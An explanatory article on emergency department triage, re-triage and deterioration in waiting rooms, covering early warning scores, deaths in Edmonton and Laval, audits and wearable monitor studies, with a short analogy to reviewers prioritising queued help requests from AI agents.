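# Deterioration and re-triage in emergency waiting rooms, and the re-ranking of queued AI help requests

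## Triage, waiting and re-triage: the basic terms

Triage is a short first assessment to decide how soon a patient in an emergency department should see a doctor. A nurse usually carries it out within minutes of the patient's arrival. The most urgent patients go straight in, and everyone else waits in order of urgency instead of order of arrival. *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*, a systematic review of the evidence, points out that a department with no queue does not need triage. The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort. Armies first used triage in the French Revolutionary Wars of the 1790s, and hospitals in the United States adopted it in the 1950s.

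The triage assessment takes a few minutes, and the wait after it can take hours. While they wait, some patients get worse, some get better and some go home. If a patient's condition changes or the nurse's initial ranking was wrong, somebody has to notice and move the patient in the queue. People who supervise AI agents can face a similar queue when the agents stop to ask questions and the questions pile up. The least important question in that queue may become the most important within an hour.

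### From the door to the doctor

Ruth, an invented 58-year-old patient, walks into an Australian emergency department at 6.10 pm with a pain in her side and vomiting since the morning. The triage nurse asks what brought her in, looks her over and takes her vital signs. The assessment should take two to five minutes and is not meant to produce a diagnosis, according to the Australasian College for Emergency Medicine's *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Australasian Triage Scale in Emergency Departments* (2023). The nurse looks for the most urgent feature, because it sets the rank, and tries to ignore how crowded the department is. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Emergency Triage Education Kit* (2024) teaches Australian nurses to do both. The nurse finds moderate pain, no dehydration and a slightly quick pulse, and puts Ruth in category 4.

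That category is an acuity level, an urgency class that usually runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). On the Australasian scale, each level has a maximum wait: zero for level 1, then 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. Canada also uses five levels, and Nova Scotia Health's public page *Understanding Emergency Department wait times and triage* gives a stopped heart as an example of level 1 and a sore throat as an example of level 5. On the Emergency Severity Index, the usual scale in the United States, levels 3, 4 and 5 depend on whether the nurse expects the patient to need several resources (roughly, tests or treatments), one or none, as *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage* explains. A level 4 on that index is therefore largely an estimate of workload, whereas on the Australasian scale it sets a time limit. Tsiftsis, Tasioulis and Bampalis (2025), in *Adult Triage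 in the Emergency Department*, found no clear advantage for any of the main scales. All of them define the top and bottom levels precisely but are less precise about levels 3 and 4. This is a problem because most patients are in those two levels, including about 85% of visits in the two South Korean hospitals that Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied in *Design and Feasibility Assessment of a Compact Emergency Unit*.

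Ruth takes a seat, and the nurse asks her to speak up if she feels worse. Her hour is up at 7.10, but no doctor is free. At 7.20 another nurse comes round the waiting room and takes Ruth's vital signs again. *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice* (Hvid, Arvig and colleagues, 2026) quotes one Danish nurse who said regular patrols like this were necessary to make sure patients did not deteriorate unseen.

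A reassessment is a later check on a waiting patient, which may or may not change the acuity level. Re-triage means assigning the level again, up or down. The two are easy to confuse, and hospital records often add to the confusion. Cha and colleagues counted 2,041 re-triages in 34,544 Korean emergency department visits, or 5.9%, and in 894 of them the patient moved to a more urgent level, most often from 4 to 3. That count leaves out patients whom a nurse checked and kept at the same level, so it cannot show whether the other 94% were stable or were never reassessed. In *Factors related to changes in severity among adult and older adult patients*, researchers at a hospital's internal medicine clinic assessed all of their 421 patients twice and found that 27.1% had moved to a more severe level and 11.2% to a less severe one. A clinic is not an emergency department, so the gap between 5.9%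 and 38% does not measure what the Korean nurses missed, but it does show how much the recorded rate of change can depend on whether every patient is reassessed. Countries differ on how often reassessment should happen. Canada has a timetable, and New Zealand is moving towards national rules.

### An early warning score, worked through

An early warning score helps the nurse at 7.20 judge whether Ruth's readings are bad. It combines vital signs into a single number, and a high number triggers a set response. The best-known score in Britain is NEWS2, from the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). The nurse gives each measurement 0 to 3 points according to how far it is from the healthy range, adds 2 if the patient is on extra oxygen, and totals the points. Here are Ruth's readings at triage and at the second check.

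| Measurement | At triage | Points | At 7.20 pm | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 97% | 0 | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 124 | 0 | 104 | 1 |
| Pulse per minute | 94 | 1 | 112 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 37.9 | 0 | 38.6 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **1** | | **7** |

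A total of 5 calls for an urgent review by a clinician, and a total of 7 calls for an emergency review. Ruth has reached 7 without a single alarming reading. Her blood pressure would be considered normal in many people, and her temperature is an ordinary fever. Adding up the points catches cases like hers, which a rule based on a single extreme reading would miss. A patient can score as high as 12 with no measurement in the extreme band.

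The score does not count pain, so Ruth could be doubled over and still score 1. A low score also does not rule out serious illness. Among 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, 5.5% of those whose first score was 4 or less died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% of those who scored 5 or 6 and 27.6% of those who scored 9 or more. The Royal College of Physicians describes the score as an aid to judgement and tells staff to take a patient to a senior colleague if they are more worried than they would be from the score alone. England's current sepsis guidance still uses NEWS2 thresholds to grade risk, according to Primary Care Notebook's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)*, a reference page for clinicians.

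Ruth now has a fever, a pain in her side and a score of 7, which together suggest sepsis from a kidney infection. The nurse re-triages her from category 4 to category 2, writes down the time and the reason, and immediately tells the senior doctor in charge, as the Australasian College for Emergency Medicine requires whenever a patient moves up because their condition has worsened. Telling the doctor is escalation, which means bringing a waiting patient to the attention of someone with the authority to act sooner. Changing the category alone would only have updated her record. A doctor sees Ruth at 7.30. If she had given up and gone home at seven, staff would have recorded her as "left without being seen".

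### Three reasons for a wrong rank

Category 4 was a fair rating for Ruth at triage, but it was wrong by 7.20 because her condition had worsened. Worsening after triage is called deterioration. A repeat check can detect it if the nurse comes in time and the change shows up in something the nurse measures or sees. The check can also detect improvement, such as when a patient's pain has gone.

Nurses also often assign the wrong level at the desk. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, estimated that this happened in about a third of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals, and that triage identified only 66% of critically ill patients. A rank that is too low (under-triage) endangers the patient, while one that is too high endangers the other people in the queue. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy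 and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, classed as under-triaged 36.7% of 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous conditions: bleeding around the brain, a tear in the wall of the aorta (aortic dissection) or a major type of heart attack.

Whether a repeat check catches a mistake like that depends on what it includes. A different nurse may see what the first overlooked. But a second set of vital signs will often match the first, since some of the deadliest conditions barely change them early on, as Tsiftsis and colleagues warn for heart attacks and strokes. If Ruth's pain came from her aorta and her readings stayed normal, a nurse could wrongly score her at 1 every half hour.

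The remaining possibility is that new information has arrived, though Ruth's condition is unchanged and the nurse's competence is not in question. Say her daughter turns up at seven with a list of medicines that includes methotrexate, which can weaken the immune system and hide the signs of an infection. Ruth is no sicker than she was a minute earlier, but she is more urgent. Measuring her blood pressure again would not reveal this. Somebody has to ask the daughter, or read a test result, and then reconsider Ruth's place in the queue. *Feasibility of point-of-care ultrasound during the emergency department triage* (Enrici Baion, Schettino and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in Turin in which nurses scanned patients with a handheld ultrasound device at the triage desk. The nurses thought the scan would have changed the urgency code for 31 of 102 patients in one group and 22 of 109 in another.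 These were the nurses' opinions, and the hospital kept to the ordinary codes throughout. Still, the scans found serious conditions, such as an aneurysm of the abdominal aorta.

In the 2025 study by Sax and colleagues, nurses ranked 16% of heart attack patients too low, at a middling level of urgency. This made almost no difference to how soon staff ordered the key test, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, because every department had a rule that nurses should get one quickly whatever the patient's rank. The typical order came in under five minutes for both correctly ranked and under-ranked patients. There was no such rule for patients with a torn aorta, and staff ordered a drug that slows the heart after 48 minutes for those ranked too low, compared with 31 minutes for those ranked correctly.

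In practice the three reasons are hard to tell apart. *Are 5-level triage systems improved by using a symptom based approach?*, a Danish study, notes that there is no consensus on what true urgency is, so researchers need a substitute measure. Sax and colleagues used the treatments and resources that patients later needed, and when they needed them. That is sensible, but it may count a nurse's correct ranking as a mistake if the patient then got worse. Raters also disagree about identical written cases, in which the patient cannot deteriorate. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, which tested an ambulance triage tool on thirty such cases, the answers for several cases spread over three or more levels. Hvid and colleagues watched a patient with headache and chest pain go from green (non-urgent) in the ambulance to orange (urgent) at the triage desk to yellow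 (in between) after a doctor's examination, all within 30 minutes. Nothing in their field note suggests that the patient's condition had changed. Each assessor knew something different, and it is hard to say which of them, if any, made an error.

The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine says patients should be re-triaged if their condition changes or if relevant new information becomes available. The rule also covers mistakes made at the triage desk, since these normally come to light as new information. Staff can therefore decide what to do with a patient without first working out whether the patient deteriorated or was wrongly triaged. Preventing the next case does require that distinction, because more frequent checks would have helped Ruth but would not help a woman with a torn aorta and normal vital signs.

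### Severity and delay cost

So far "urgent" has covered both severity, which is how ill the patient is now, and delay cost, which is the harm that each further minute of waiting adds. The two don't always match. The Department of Health and Aged Care defines urgency by the need to prevent deterioration or further suffering, and warns that a patient with low urgency may still be severely ill.

Take two more invented patients. One is a woman with advanced liver failure, yellow and swollen, whose condition has not changed in a week. She will need a hospital bed and may not live out the year. The other is a man with a wasp sting. His pulse and oxygen are normal, but the rash has spread from his wrist to his neck in ten minutes and his voice is getting hoarse. By any measure of organ damage, she is far more ill. Suppose that waiting adds 0.1 units of harm a minute for her and 2 for him, and that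 one doctor needs 20 minutes with each. Seeing her first adds 40 units of harm through his wait, while seeing him first adds 2 through hers. The severity of her illness affects this calculation only so far as it makes waiting worse for her.

Measurements of the harm caused by delay are harder to find, but a few exist. Earlier studies cited by Sax and colleagues put the death rate from a tear in the part of the aorta nearest the heart at 0.5% to 2% for each hour after symptoms begin. At that rate, an hour's delay would lead to the death of between one patient in 200 and one in 50. Patients with a torn aorta who were ranked too low spent about an hour longer in the department before moving on to definitive care (359 minutes against 295). The low rank may not explain all of that hour, and the death rates do not apply to every kind of tear.

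The Australasian scale already mixes the two ideas. A patient belongs in category 2 if the condition is serious enough, or "deteriorating so rapidly", that life or an organ is at risk within ten minutes. An otherwise healthy person with acid in one eye also belongs there, as does anyone in very severe pain, for humane reasons. But a triage nurse sees the patient once, and one set of readings shows how ill the patient is, not how fast they are getting worse. After scoring 1 at the desk, Ruth could have stayed stable all evening or had sepsis by half past seven. Only the second score, an hour later, showed which way her condition was changing and how fast.

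### When an AI agent is the one waiting

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. A help request is a question or request for approval that the agent sends to a person, called the reviewer. For example, an agent moving a company's customer records to a new database might ask whether it may delete the old copies. While the request waits, the agent may be paused and make no progress. It may instead have independent work to do, meaning parts of the task that do not need the answer, such as checking the records it has already moved. The wait then does little harm until that work runs out. Or the agent may be holding something that others need, such as a lock that stops every other program from writing to the database, so the wait delays them too. The question and the damage from a wrong answer are the same in each case, but the harm from delay differs,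 and it can change several times before the reviewer reads the request.

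## Deaths after waits with chest pain in Edmonton and Quebec

Ruth was lucky that her second check got her to a doctor. Two real patients in Canada, one in Edmonton and one in Laval, near Montreal, also had tests while they waited with chest pain, but both died. Staff gave each patient an early electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, saw nothing alarming in it, and left the patient to wait.

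### Nearly eight hours at the Grey Nuns

Prashant Sreekumar (some reports spell his first name Prashanth) was a 44-year-old accountant with three children. On 22 December 2025 he went to work as usual. A few hours later he phoned his wife to say that his chest hurt and he was losing the sight in his left eye, according to *Family grieving, government investigating after man dies waiting in Edmonton ER* (Scace, 2025). A client drove him to the Grey Nuns Community Hospital, where he checked in at triage and sat down in the waiting room.

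His father, Kumar, soon joined him, and later described the wait in Global News' *Edmonton father, 44, dies in hospital after waiting 8 hours in ER*. Sreekumar told his father and the staff that his pain was 15 out of 10. Staff did an ECG and, the family says, told him that it showed nothing significant and that he should keep waiting. They offered him Tylenol. Nurses returned to take his blood pressure, and Kumar watched it rise: "It went up, up, and up." After more than eight hours by this first account, or nearly eight by later ones, staff called Sreekumar into the treatment area. He sat for perhaps ten seconds, stood up, put his hand to his chest and collapsed. Nurses called for help, but he died.

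Nurses did check on him, and a family friend, Varinder Bhullar, told Calgary Journal (2025) that the first checks had found nothing abnormal. Covenant Health, which runs the hospital, declined to discuss his care for privacy reasons, and the Global News report doesn't give his acuity level, his blood pressure readings or the times of the checks. Those details matter. Severe pain alone could explain a moderate rise in blood pressure, but a very large rise should worry anyone.

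An early warning score such as NEWS2 might not have helped, because it doesn't include pain and gives no points for a systolic pressure from 111 to 219. A patient's blood pressure can therefore rise at every check without adding to the score. Sreekumar's failing eyesight may have been a more useful clue, if the triage nurse knew about it. Chest pain with loss of vision is a reason to look beyond the heart, because a tear in the aorta can cause chest pain and also reduce the blood supply to the head.

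Early reports gave the cause of death as an apparent cardiac arrest, which means his heart stopped but doesn't explain why. The details above don't establish the cause either. The case went to the province's chief medical examiner.

### The fatality inquiry

In January 2026 Matt Jones, then Alberta's minister for hospitals, ordered a fatality inquiry, an independent investigation led by a judge (Snowdon, *Alberta orders fatality inquiry into death of man at Edmonton emergency room*). Clinical and quality reviews were already under way within about a week of the death. Those reviews stay confidential, but the judge's report will be public (CP24, 2026). Jones said the province owed the family and all Albertans a public review of this case (Global News, 2026).

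Acute Care Alberta, the agency in charge of the province's hospitals, released a separate review in March. It made 16 recommendations, including more staff, according to Lethbridge News Now's *Alberta health agency makes 16 recommendations in wake of December ER death* (2026). The hospitals may well need more staff, but that does not explain why this particular man was left waiting.

The inquiry was under way by 19 October 2026. *Man that died in Edmonton ER room needed immediate intervention* (Mulcahy, 2026) reported a surgeon's view that Sreekumar had needed immediate intervention. This is good evidence about the harm caused by the delay, which was very great in the surgeon's view. It is weaker evidence about the triage, because the surgeon knew the outcome and the triage nurse had only a complaint, a tracing and a few readings. To assess how Sreekumar was ranked, the judge needs to know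 what staff could have recognised and when. If the danger was detectable when he arrived, someone needed to reconsider the cause of his pain, and more frequent blood pressure checks would have been the wrong remedy. If he became much sicker in the fifth hour, the later checks matter more.

The inquiry has not reported. Its hearings were due to continue in December 2026, according to Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta says doctors are now working in triage at six emergency departments* (2026).

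### A raised priority that changed nothing

A coroner has already reported on the Quebec case. An ambulance took Mimi St-Georges, 61, to the Cité-de-la-Santé hospital in Laval on 9 May with chest pain. Staff did an ECG, found it normal and judged her less urgent, although the pain persisted. When the pain got worse, they raised her triage priority, but she stayed in the waiting room. She had been there almost three hours in all when she lost consciousness, and she died in the resuscitation room. The autopsy found that her ascending aorta, the part nearest the heart, had torn and then ruptured. This account comes from La Presse Canadienne's *Un coroner demande un réexamen après un décès survenu aux urgences* (2026), which covers coroner Steeve Poisson's report of 10 November.

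Poisson classed the death as natural, a finding about its cause that does not clear the hospital of fault. He wrote that the circumstances raised questions about how staff had assessed, prioritised and reassessed her. He recommended that the Laval branch of Santé Québec, the body that runs the province's public health system, examine the case and make any necessary corrections.

The normal ECG alone doesn't explain this death, because the staff raised her rank when her pain got worse, and she still remained in the same room. Ruth's nurse escalated Ruth's case to a senior doctor. Here, either nobody did that or nobody could act on it.

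It is also uncertain whether a quicker response would have saved her. At the hourly death rates given earlier for this kind of tear, roughly 1.5% to 6% of patients would die during a three-hour wait. So there is usually time to find the tear, but a department can also leave such patients waiting many times without a death and conclude that its habits are safe.

### What one normal test rules out

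A standard ECG records about ten seconds of the heart's electrical activity. When a clot completely blocks one of the heart's arteries, the lack of blood to the muscle usually changes the tracing in a recognisable way, so a normal tracing makes a major heart attack at that moment much less likely. It does not rule out a heart attack that begins later, or a smaller one, which doctors check for with blood tests, often repeated over some hours. An ECG is also little help in detecting a torn aorta, because the aorta is a blood vessel outside the heart. The tracing can be normal despite the tear, which doctors usually find with a CT scan.

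Chest pain gets a high rank at triage because several dangerous conditions cause it, and an ECG mainly tests for one of them, heart attack. Giving everyone a quick ECG protects heart attack patients whom nurses rank too low, as Sax and colleagues found. But the reassuring result arrives before anyone has tested for the other conditions, and staff can start to treat "no sign of a heart attack" as "not urgent" without anyone deciding to.

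Some invented numbers help show how much reassurance is justified. Suppose 1,000 people arrive with severe chest pain, and staff do an ECG at once and ask about the pain again an hour later.

| Group | Heart attack | Torn aorta | Neither | Share in danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on arrival | 40 | 5 | 955 | 4.5% |
| First ECG normal | 10 | 3 | 800 | 1.6% |
| First ECG normal, pain still severe after an hour | 8 | 3 | 200 | 5.2% |

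A normal ECG cuts the share of patients in danger by almost two-thirds. Nearly all of that drop comes from heart attacks, whose share falls from 4% to 1.2%, while the share with a torn aorta only falls from 0.5% to about 0.4%. Among patients whose pain persists after a normal ECG (the bottom row), the share in danger is slightly higher than it was among all patients on arrival. St-Georges belonged in that row, and so did Sreekumar if his family's account is right.

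This result depends heavily on the assumption that severe pain from harmless causes eases within the hour in three out of four patients. If it eased in only one out of four, the bottom row would contain 600 harmless cases instead of 200, the share in danger would be 1.8%, and staff would learn almost nothing from asking again. The true figure will vary with the patients and the painkillers they get. Pain that gets worse, as hers did, is in any case a stronger warning than pain that continues unchanged.

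### Moving a patient down

Suppose that seeing a patient promptly causes 1 unit of harm to the rest of the queue, and that leaving a dangerous case to wait causes 50. Prompt care is then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 50, or 2%. Because the same threshold applies in both directions, a nurse can move a patient up on a 2% suspicion but has to be 98% sure that the patient is safe before moving them down.

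On the invented figures, the downgrade after a normal ECG is correct because 1.6% is below the threshold, but an hour later, at 5.2%, it is wrong. If a missed case were weighted at 100 units, the threshold would be 1% and even the first downgrade would be a mistake. The ratio is a matter of judgement, and experienced doctors could reasonably disagree about it.

It is also harder to notice that a nurse has ranked a patient too low than too high. A doctor soon sees a patient who was ranked too high and finds the mistake. A patient ranked too low waits longer and, under a timetable such as Canada's, is due for fewer checks in the meantime, so the mistake can go unnoticed until the patient collapses.

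Emergency staff can reasonably reply that a department cannot function if no test may ever lower a patient's rank. In the example, 813 of the 1,000 patients have a normal ECG. If they all stayed near the front, a person with a stroke would wait behind hundreds of people with strained muscles. Something like this already happens. Scott MacLean, an emergency doctor in Edmonton, said that patients who should see a doctor within 15 to 20 minutes sometimes wait five hours or more, according to CanHealth's *Doctors count 6 preventable deaths in Alberta EDs* (2026).

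The reply refutes the case for banning downgrades, but it does not justify leaving a downgrade in place for the rest of the wait. Suppose staff lower the rank after a normal ECG and raise it again for anyone whose pain is still severe an hour later. This puts 211 patients near the front instead of 813, including 11 of the 13 who are in danger. Those 11 are delayed by an hour, and the other two, heart attack patients whose pain eased, stay at the lower rank. These are real drawbacks, but the policy looks better than either never downgrading or never reversing a downgrade. It requires a nurse to come back and ask about the pain as well as take the blood pressure, or a relative to have some recognised way of raising the alarm.

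### The doctors' list

The Laval hospital raised the patient's rank again, but that was not enough. Doctors in Alberta say the usual problem is that they know which patients are urgent but have nowhere to put them. After Sreekumar's death, emergency doctors across the province began collecting cases in which they believed delay had harmed patients. Paul Parks, an emergency doctor in Medicine Hat and a past president of the Alberta Medical Association, sent the list to provincial officials on 11 January 2026. It had at least 27 cases from two weeks, including six deaths the doctors considered potentially preventable.

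One of the dead was another middle-aged man with chest pain who, the doctors say, spent eight hours in a waiting room before a bed came free. The document describes his case as "exactly like" the one at the Grey Nuns. Other patients were still alive when Parks sent the list, including a 50-year-old woman with a torn aorta and a history of similar trouble, who waited eight and a half hours. A man in his 70s had a major heart attack in the waiting room and, the doctors say, did not get a bed for two hours.

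These are allegations. The doctors left out dates and places to protect privacy and chose the cases to make a point to the government, and Acute Care Alberta would not comment on them. The list cannot show how common such harm is, or how many of the six would have lived with faster care, but it is better evidence of what can go wrong. A man who has already had a heart attack in front of the staff needs a bed rather than a better ranking. MacLean blames a shortage of hospital space and staff, and says Edmonton's population has doubled since the city last built a new hospital, in 1988.

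### Alberta's triage physicians

The government's main measure for waiting rooms is the triage liaison physician, a doctor who works among patients who have not yet been called in. Jones announced the role for hospitals in Calgary and Edmonton in January, on the same day as the inquiry. The doctors had still not started in June, according to CBC's *Still no triage liaison physicians in Alberta ERs* (2026). Calgary Dispatch attributes the delay to negotiations over contracts and operating details. *Alberta's hospital triage program in operation after months of delays* (Baig, 2026) reports that the programme formally launched on 16 October and that Premier Danielle Smith said on 7 November that six emergency departments had doctors in place. Edmonton's busiest emergency department was not one of them, according to CTV News' *Triage doctors now working at 6 hospitals in Alberta* (2026).

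These doctors are supposed to assess waiting patients sooner, spot those who may be deteriorating, and start tests, scans and treatment before a bed is free, according to the Government of Alberta's *Strengthening emergency departments* (2026). Those duties fit what went wrong in the two deaths fairly well. A doctor who hears that the pain is no better after a normal ECG can reconsider the diagnosis and order a CT scan immediately. When a nurse raises a patient's rank, a doctor with the authority to act on it is also nearby. This can be done without a bed. Staff assessed the woman on the doctors' list who had a torn aorta entirely in the waiting room before rushing her to surgery, although it took them eight and a half hours to get that far.

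Emergency doctors have cautioned that putting a physician in triage will not necessarily relieve overcrowding, which they attribute to high demand, too few ward beds and delays in discharging patients. A triage physician can find a torn aorta, but the patient still needs an operating theatre and then a bed. If a hospital moves a doctor from the treatment area to triage, patients in the treatment area will wait longer, and Calgary Dispatch reports that the province has yet to disclose the number of extra physician hours.

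By early November the government had published no comparison of waiting times before and after the change. A simple comparison will be hard to interpret. The Government of Alberta also announced in *Health system ready for respiratory virus season* (2026) that it had permanently opened more than 221 hospital spaces and was preparing 194 temporary ones. Shorter waits could be due to the added spaces, and longer ones to a bad flu season. A more direct measure would be the time from when a waiting patient gets worse to when a doctor examines them, which the hospitals could compare between shifts with and without a triage physician.

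## How often waiting patients get worse, and what monitoring detects

A hospital can measure how quickly it responded to a waiting patient who got worse only if someone knows when that happened, and often nobody does because nobody was taking measurements. Researchers have tried to fill this gap by auditing records and attaching monitors to patients. They report deterioration rates ranging from about one patient in three to one in several thousand. Much of that variation comes from differences in what they counted as deterioration. Very few of the patients they studied were in a waiting room, so most of the rates describe people who already had a bed or cubicle.

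### Normal on arrival, abnormal within a day

Henriksen, Brabrand and Lassen (2014), in *Prognosis and Risk Factors for Deterioration in Patients*, reviewed a year of records from the medical emergency department at Odense University Hospital in Denmark. Of 4,292 patients with a full set of first readings, 1,440 had every reading in the normal range: a systolic blood pressure above 100, a pulse of 50 to 90, 8 to 20 breaths a minute, a temperature of 36 to 38°C, full alertness, and an oxygen saturation of at least 94% without extra oxygen (90% for people with chronic lung disease). Ruth's pulse of 94 at triage would have excluded her. Of these 1,440 patients, 446 (31.0%) deteriorated, meaning that at least one reading left its range between 2 and 24 hours after arrival.

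The threshold is low, since a pulse of 91 is enough to meet it. Only two of the 1,440 patients went to intensive care within 24 hours.

Although the changes were small, 7.9% of the patients who deteriorated died within 30 days, compared with 1.9% of the others. The death rate was 5.7% for patients with one abnormal reading, 12.1% for those with two and 15.2% for those with three or more. These figures are not adjusted for age, which explains some of the gap, because older patients were also more likely to deteriorate. The odds of deteriorating were about 1.8 times as high for patients aged 65 to 84 as for those under 40. They were 1.35 times as high for patients who had come through the hospital's general emergency department as for those referred by a doctor outside the hospital. Patients with an order not to attempt resuscitation had 3.8 times the odds, but there were only 18 of them. Among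 patients who left with a diagnosis of lung disease, 64% had deteriorated.

The hospital had already admitted all 1,440 patients to a unit where nurses took readings at least every eight hours, so none of them was in a waiting room. When a patient's oxygen level fell out of range, the first record of it typically came 7.5 hours after arrival. For temperature, it came after 12.5 hours. Many patients have seen a doctor by then. The timing also depends on when nurses took readings, and Henriksen and colleagues treated missing later readings as normal, which would make 31.0% too low by their own definition. Normal first readings don't reliably show that a patient will stay stable for a whole day, especially an older patient, but the study gives no rate of deterioration for the first three hours in a waiting room.

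### Thirteen patients in an Australian waiting room

An Australian audit used stricter criteria for deterioration and noted where each patient was. In *The Prevalence and Management of Deteriorating Patients in an Australian Emergency Department*, Connell, Endacott and Cooper (2020) searched the records of all 2,668 patients who came to one department in two weeks of July 2018. They found readings that should oblige staff to raise the alarm, such as a systolic blood pressure below 90, in 269 patients (10.08%).

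The researchers then looked closely at 110 of these patients. They left out people with a plan not to resuscitate, and people in the top two triage categories unless their readings had first settled for an hour. The hospital required whoever recorded the alarming reading to tell both the nurse and the doctor in charge, and to note in writing that they had done so.

| Where the patient was | Patients who deteriorated | Staff escalated | No escalation on record |
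|---|---|---|---|
| Resuscitation cubicles | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| General cubicles | 58 | 33 | 25 |
| Fast track (minor cases) | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Short-stay unit | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Waiting room | 13 | 2 | 11 |

Of these patients, 13 were in the waiting room and 97 were already in treatment areas. The 13 were about one in 200 of everyone who arrived. This probably understates the rate of deterioration in the waiting room, because the audit relied on recorded readings. Hospital policy called for hourly checks there too, but the audit could not count a patient whom nobody measured. It also doesn't report how many people waited or for how long, which a proper rate would need.

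The last column is more troubling because in 11 of the 13 waiting-room cases, staff recorded the reading but, as far as the records show, did not tell the people in charge. Some nurses may have told the doctor without noting it. Thirteen patients are also too few for a firm comparison. After Connell and colleagues adjusted for other factors, the odds of escalation in the waiting room could have been anywhere from about a hundredth to more than twice the odds in the ordinary cubicles. Occupancy, new arrivals and staffing levels made no significant difference to whether staff escalated, so a busy shift is not an obvious explanation.

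### Unexpected cardiac arrests in Gdańsk

Cardiac arrest is a clear case of deterioration. *Frequency, Prognosis, and Clinical Features of Unexpected versus Expected Cardiac Arrest* (Szaruta-Raflesz, Łopaciński and Siemiński, 2024) covers three years of cardiac arrests at a university hospital's emergency department in Gdańsk. It classes an arrest as unexpected if it happened in the waiting area or the observation area, where staff put patients they consider stable. There were 38 unexpected arrests among 90,628 patients, or about one in 2,400. Of those 38 patients, 26 died, and seven had been given the second-lowest of five ranks at triage.

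The researchers give one total for the two areas, so the number in the waiting area is unknown. Of the 38 patients who arrested, three did so before triage, just after an ambulance brought them in, and three more between triage and a doctor's examination. The other 32 had already seen a doctor, and 18 of them were waiting for a bed on a ward. The department's re-triage timetable was for patients who had not yet seen a doctor, so it no longer applied to most of those who arrested. Better checks on the queue for a doctor could have reached at most three of the 38, or one in 30,000 of all patients.

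This count covers only the worst failures. If a nurse noticed a patient getting worse and moved them to the resuscitation area before their heart stopped, the arrest would be classed as expected, or might never happen.

### Earlier alarms from a wearable monitor

A machine could monitor patients continuously if nurses measure too seldom. Researchers in Edinburgh strapped wireless monitors to the arms of 250 emergency patients in categories 2 and 3 of the Manchester scale, the second and third most urgent of its five levels. They followed each patient for up to four hours. Nurses carried on with their usual checks and did not see the device's readings. Only 18 patients were in a waiting room, and the rest were in treatment areas. Fifty-one patients also had ordinary wired monitors.

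Deterioration here meant any rise in the patient's early warning score, even by one point, so a patient whose breathing slowed from 12 breaths a minute to 11 counted. Usual care detected at least one deterioration in 82 patients (32.8%), and the device did so in 220 (88%). Where both detected one, the device did so a median of 34 minutes earlier. It was 24 minutes earlier than the wired monitors and 65 minutes earlier than the nurses' manual checks. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* (Sossong, Kalaydjian and colleagues, 2026) cites the average lead of 39 minutes in its review of the evidence on wearables.

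The lead is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly three-quarters of the patients were on hourly checks, and a device that alerts for almost nine patients out of ten will often do so before the nurse's next visit whether or not anything is wrong. In 144 patients the device gave an alert and usual care did not. The researchers had no independent standard for judging those alerts, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. If all 144 were false, about two-thirds of the patients with a device alert had a false alarm. If all were real, usual care missed nearly two-thirds of the patients who deteriorated. The makers had set the device, a prototype, to be very sensitive, and later made it less sensitive by averaging readings over short periods. The manufacturer paid for the study and employed three of the researchers.

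Missing data were a smaller problem. Timings were missing for 3 of the 76 patients for whom both methods gave an alert. Seven patients took the device off, and staff or equipment problems ended monitoring for six others.

The staff response to the 82 patients whose deterioration showed up in usual care matters more to anyone thinking of buying such a device. Staff escalated 14 cases to a clinician or senior nurse. Another 8 didn't need escalating, for instance because a senior doctor was already with the patient. Staff noticed the change in 37 cases but decided not to act, and they missed it in 23. A louder or earlier alarm might have helped in the 23 cases they missed, but it would probably have made no difference in the 37 where they chose not to act. Many of those 37 decisions may have been right, because even a small change could count as deterioration.

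### Monitors in a Vienna waiting area

In *Surveillance of Patients in the Waiting Area*, Hubner, Schober and colleagues (2015) enrolled 230 patients at Vienna's university hospital, more than half of them with chest pain. Four dropped out, and the other 226 were all monitored in the waiting area. They wore a blood pressure cuff, a finger sensor and a chest sensor for a median of about three hours. The system took pulse, breathing and oxygen readings every 15 minutes and blood pressure every 30, and sent them to screens at the triage desk and in the staff break room.

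The researchers collected 684 hours of readings with the system and lost none to technical faults. But no patient needed an urgent decision in that time, whether because of the monitor's readings or for any other reason, so the study could not test whether the system detects patients who are getting worse. The researchers did not report on false alarms and had no data on patients' health outcomes. In 69% of the staff questionnaires, the user agreed that the system made it easy to spot patients who needed immediate help, although no patient in the study needed it.

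None of the 226 patients had an emergency, so the rate for patients like these is unlikely to be much above 1.3%. At that rate, 226 patients in a row without an emergency would happen about one time in twenty. Hubner and colleagues guessed that in a department with nearly 100,000 visits a year, 15 devices would "rescue" one patient a year and catch one a day before the condition became life-threatening. One a day is about one visit in 270, which is similar to the rate implied by the 13 patients in the Australian audit. It is still a guess, and the case for the devices depends heavily on whether a hospital counts the one rescue a year or the one early detection a day.

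Eleven years later, the evidence for emergency departments has hardly changed. Sossong and colleagues searched for studies published up to July 2026 and found only feasibility tests, accuracy tests and prediction models. There is more data from hospital wards, where patients with wearables had 0.71 times the odds of a major complication. The margin of error ran from 0.38 to 1.31, so the devices could help a lot or do modest harm. One pooled analysis found fewer deaths, but others did not. Dong and Yang (2026) argue in *From perception to response*, a review of wearables on wards, that the value of monitoring depends on whether staff respond to the readings in time. A newer randomised trial, whose protocol was published in December 2025 as *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, covers patients recovering from surgery on a ward. It may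 settle whether the devices help there, but the result may not apply to waiting rooms, where patients have no diagnosis yet and far fewer nurses near them.

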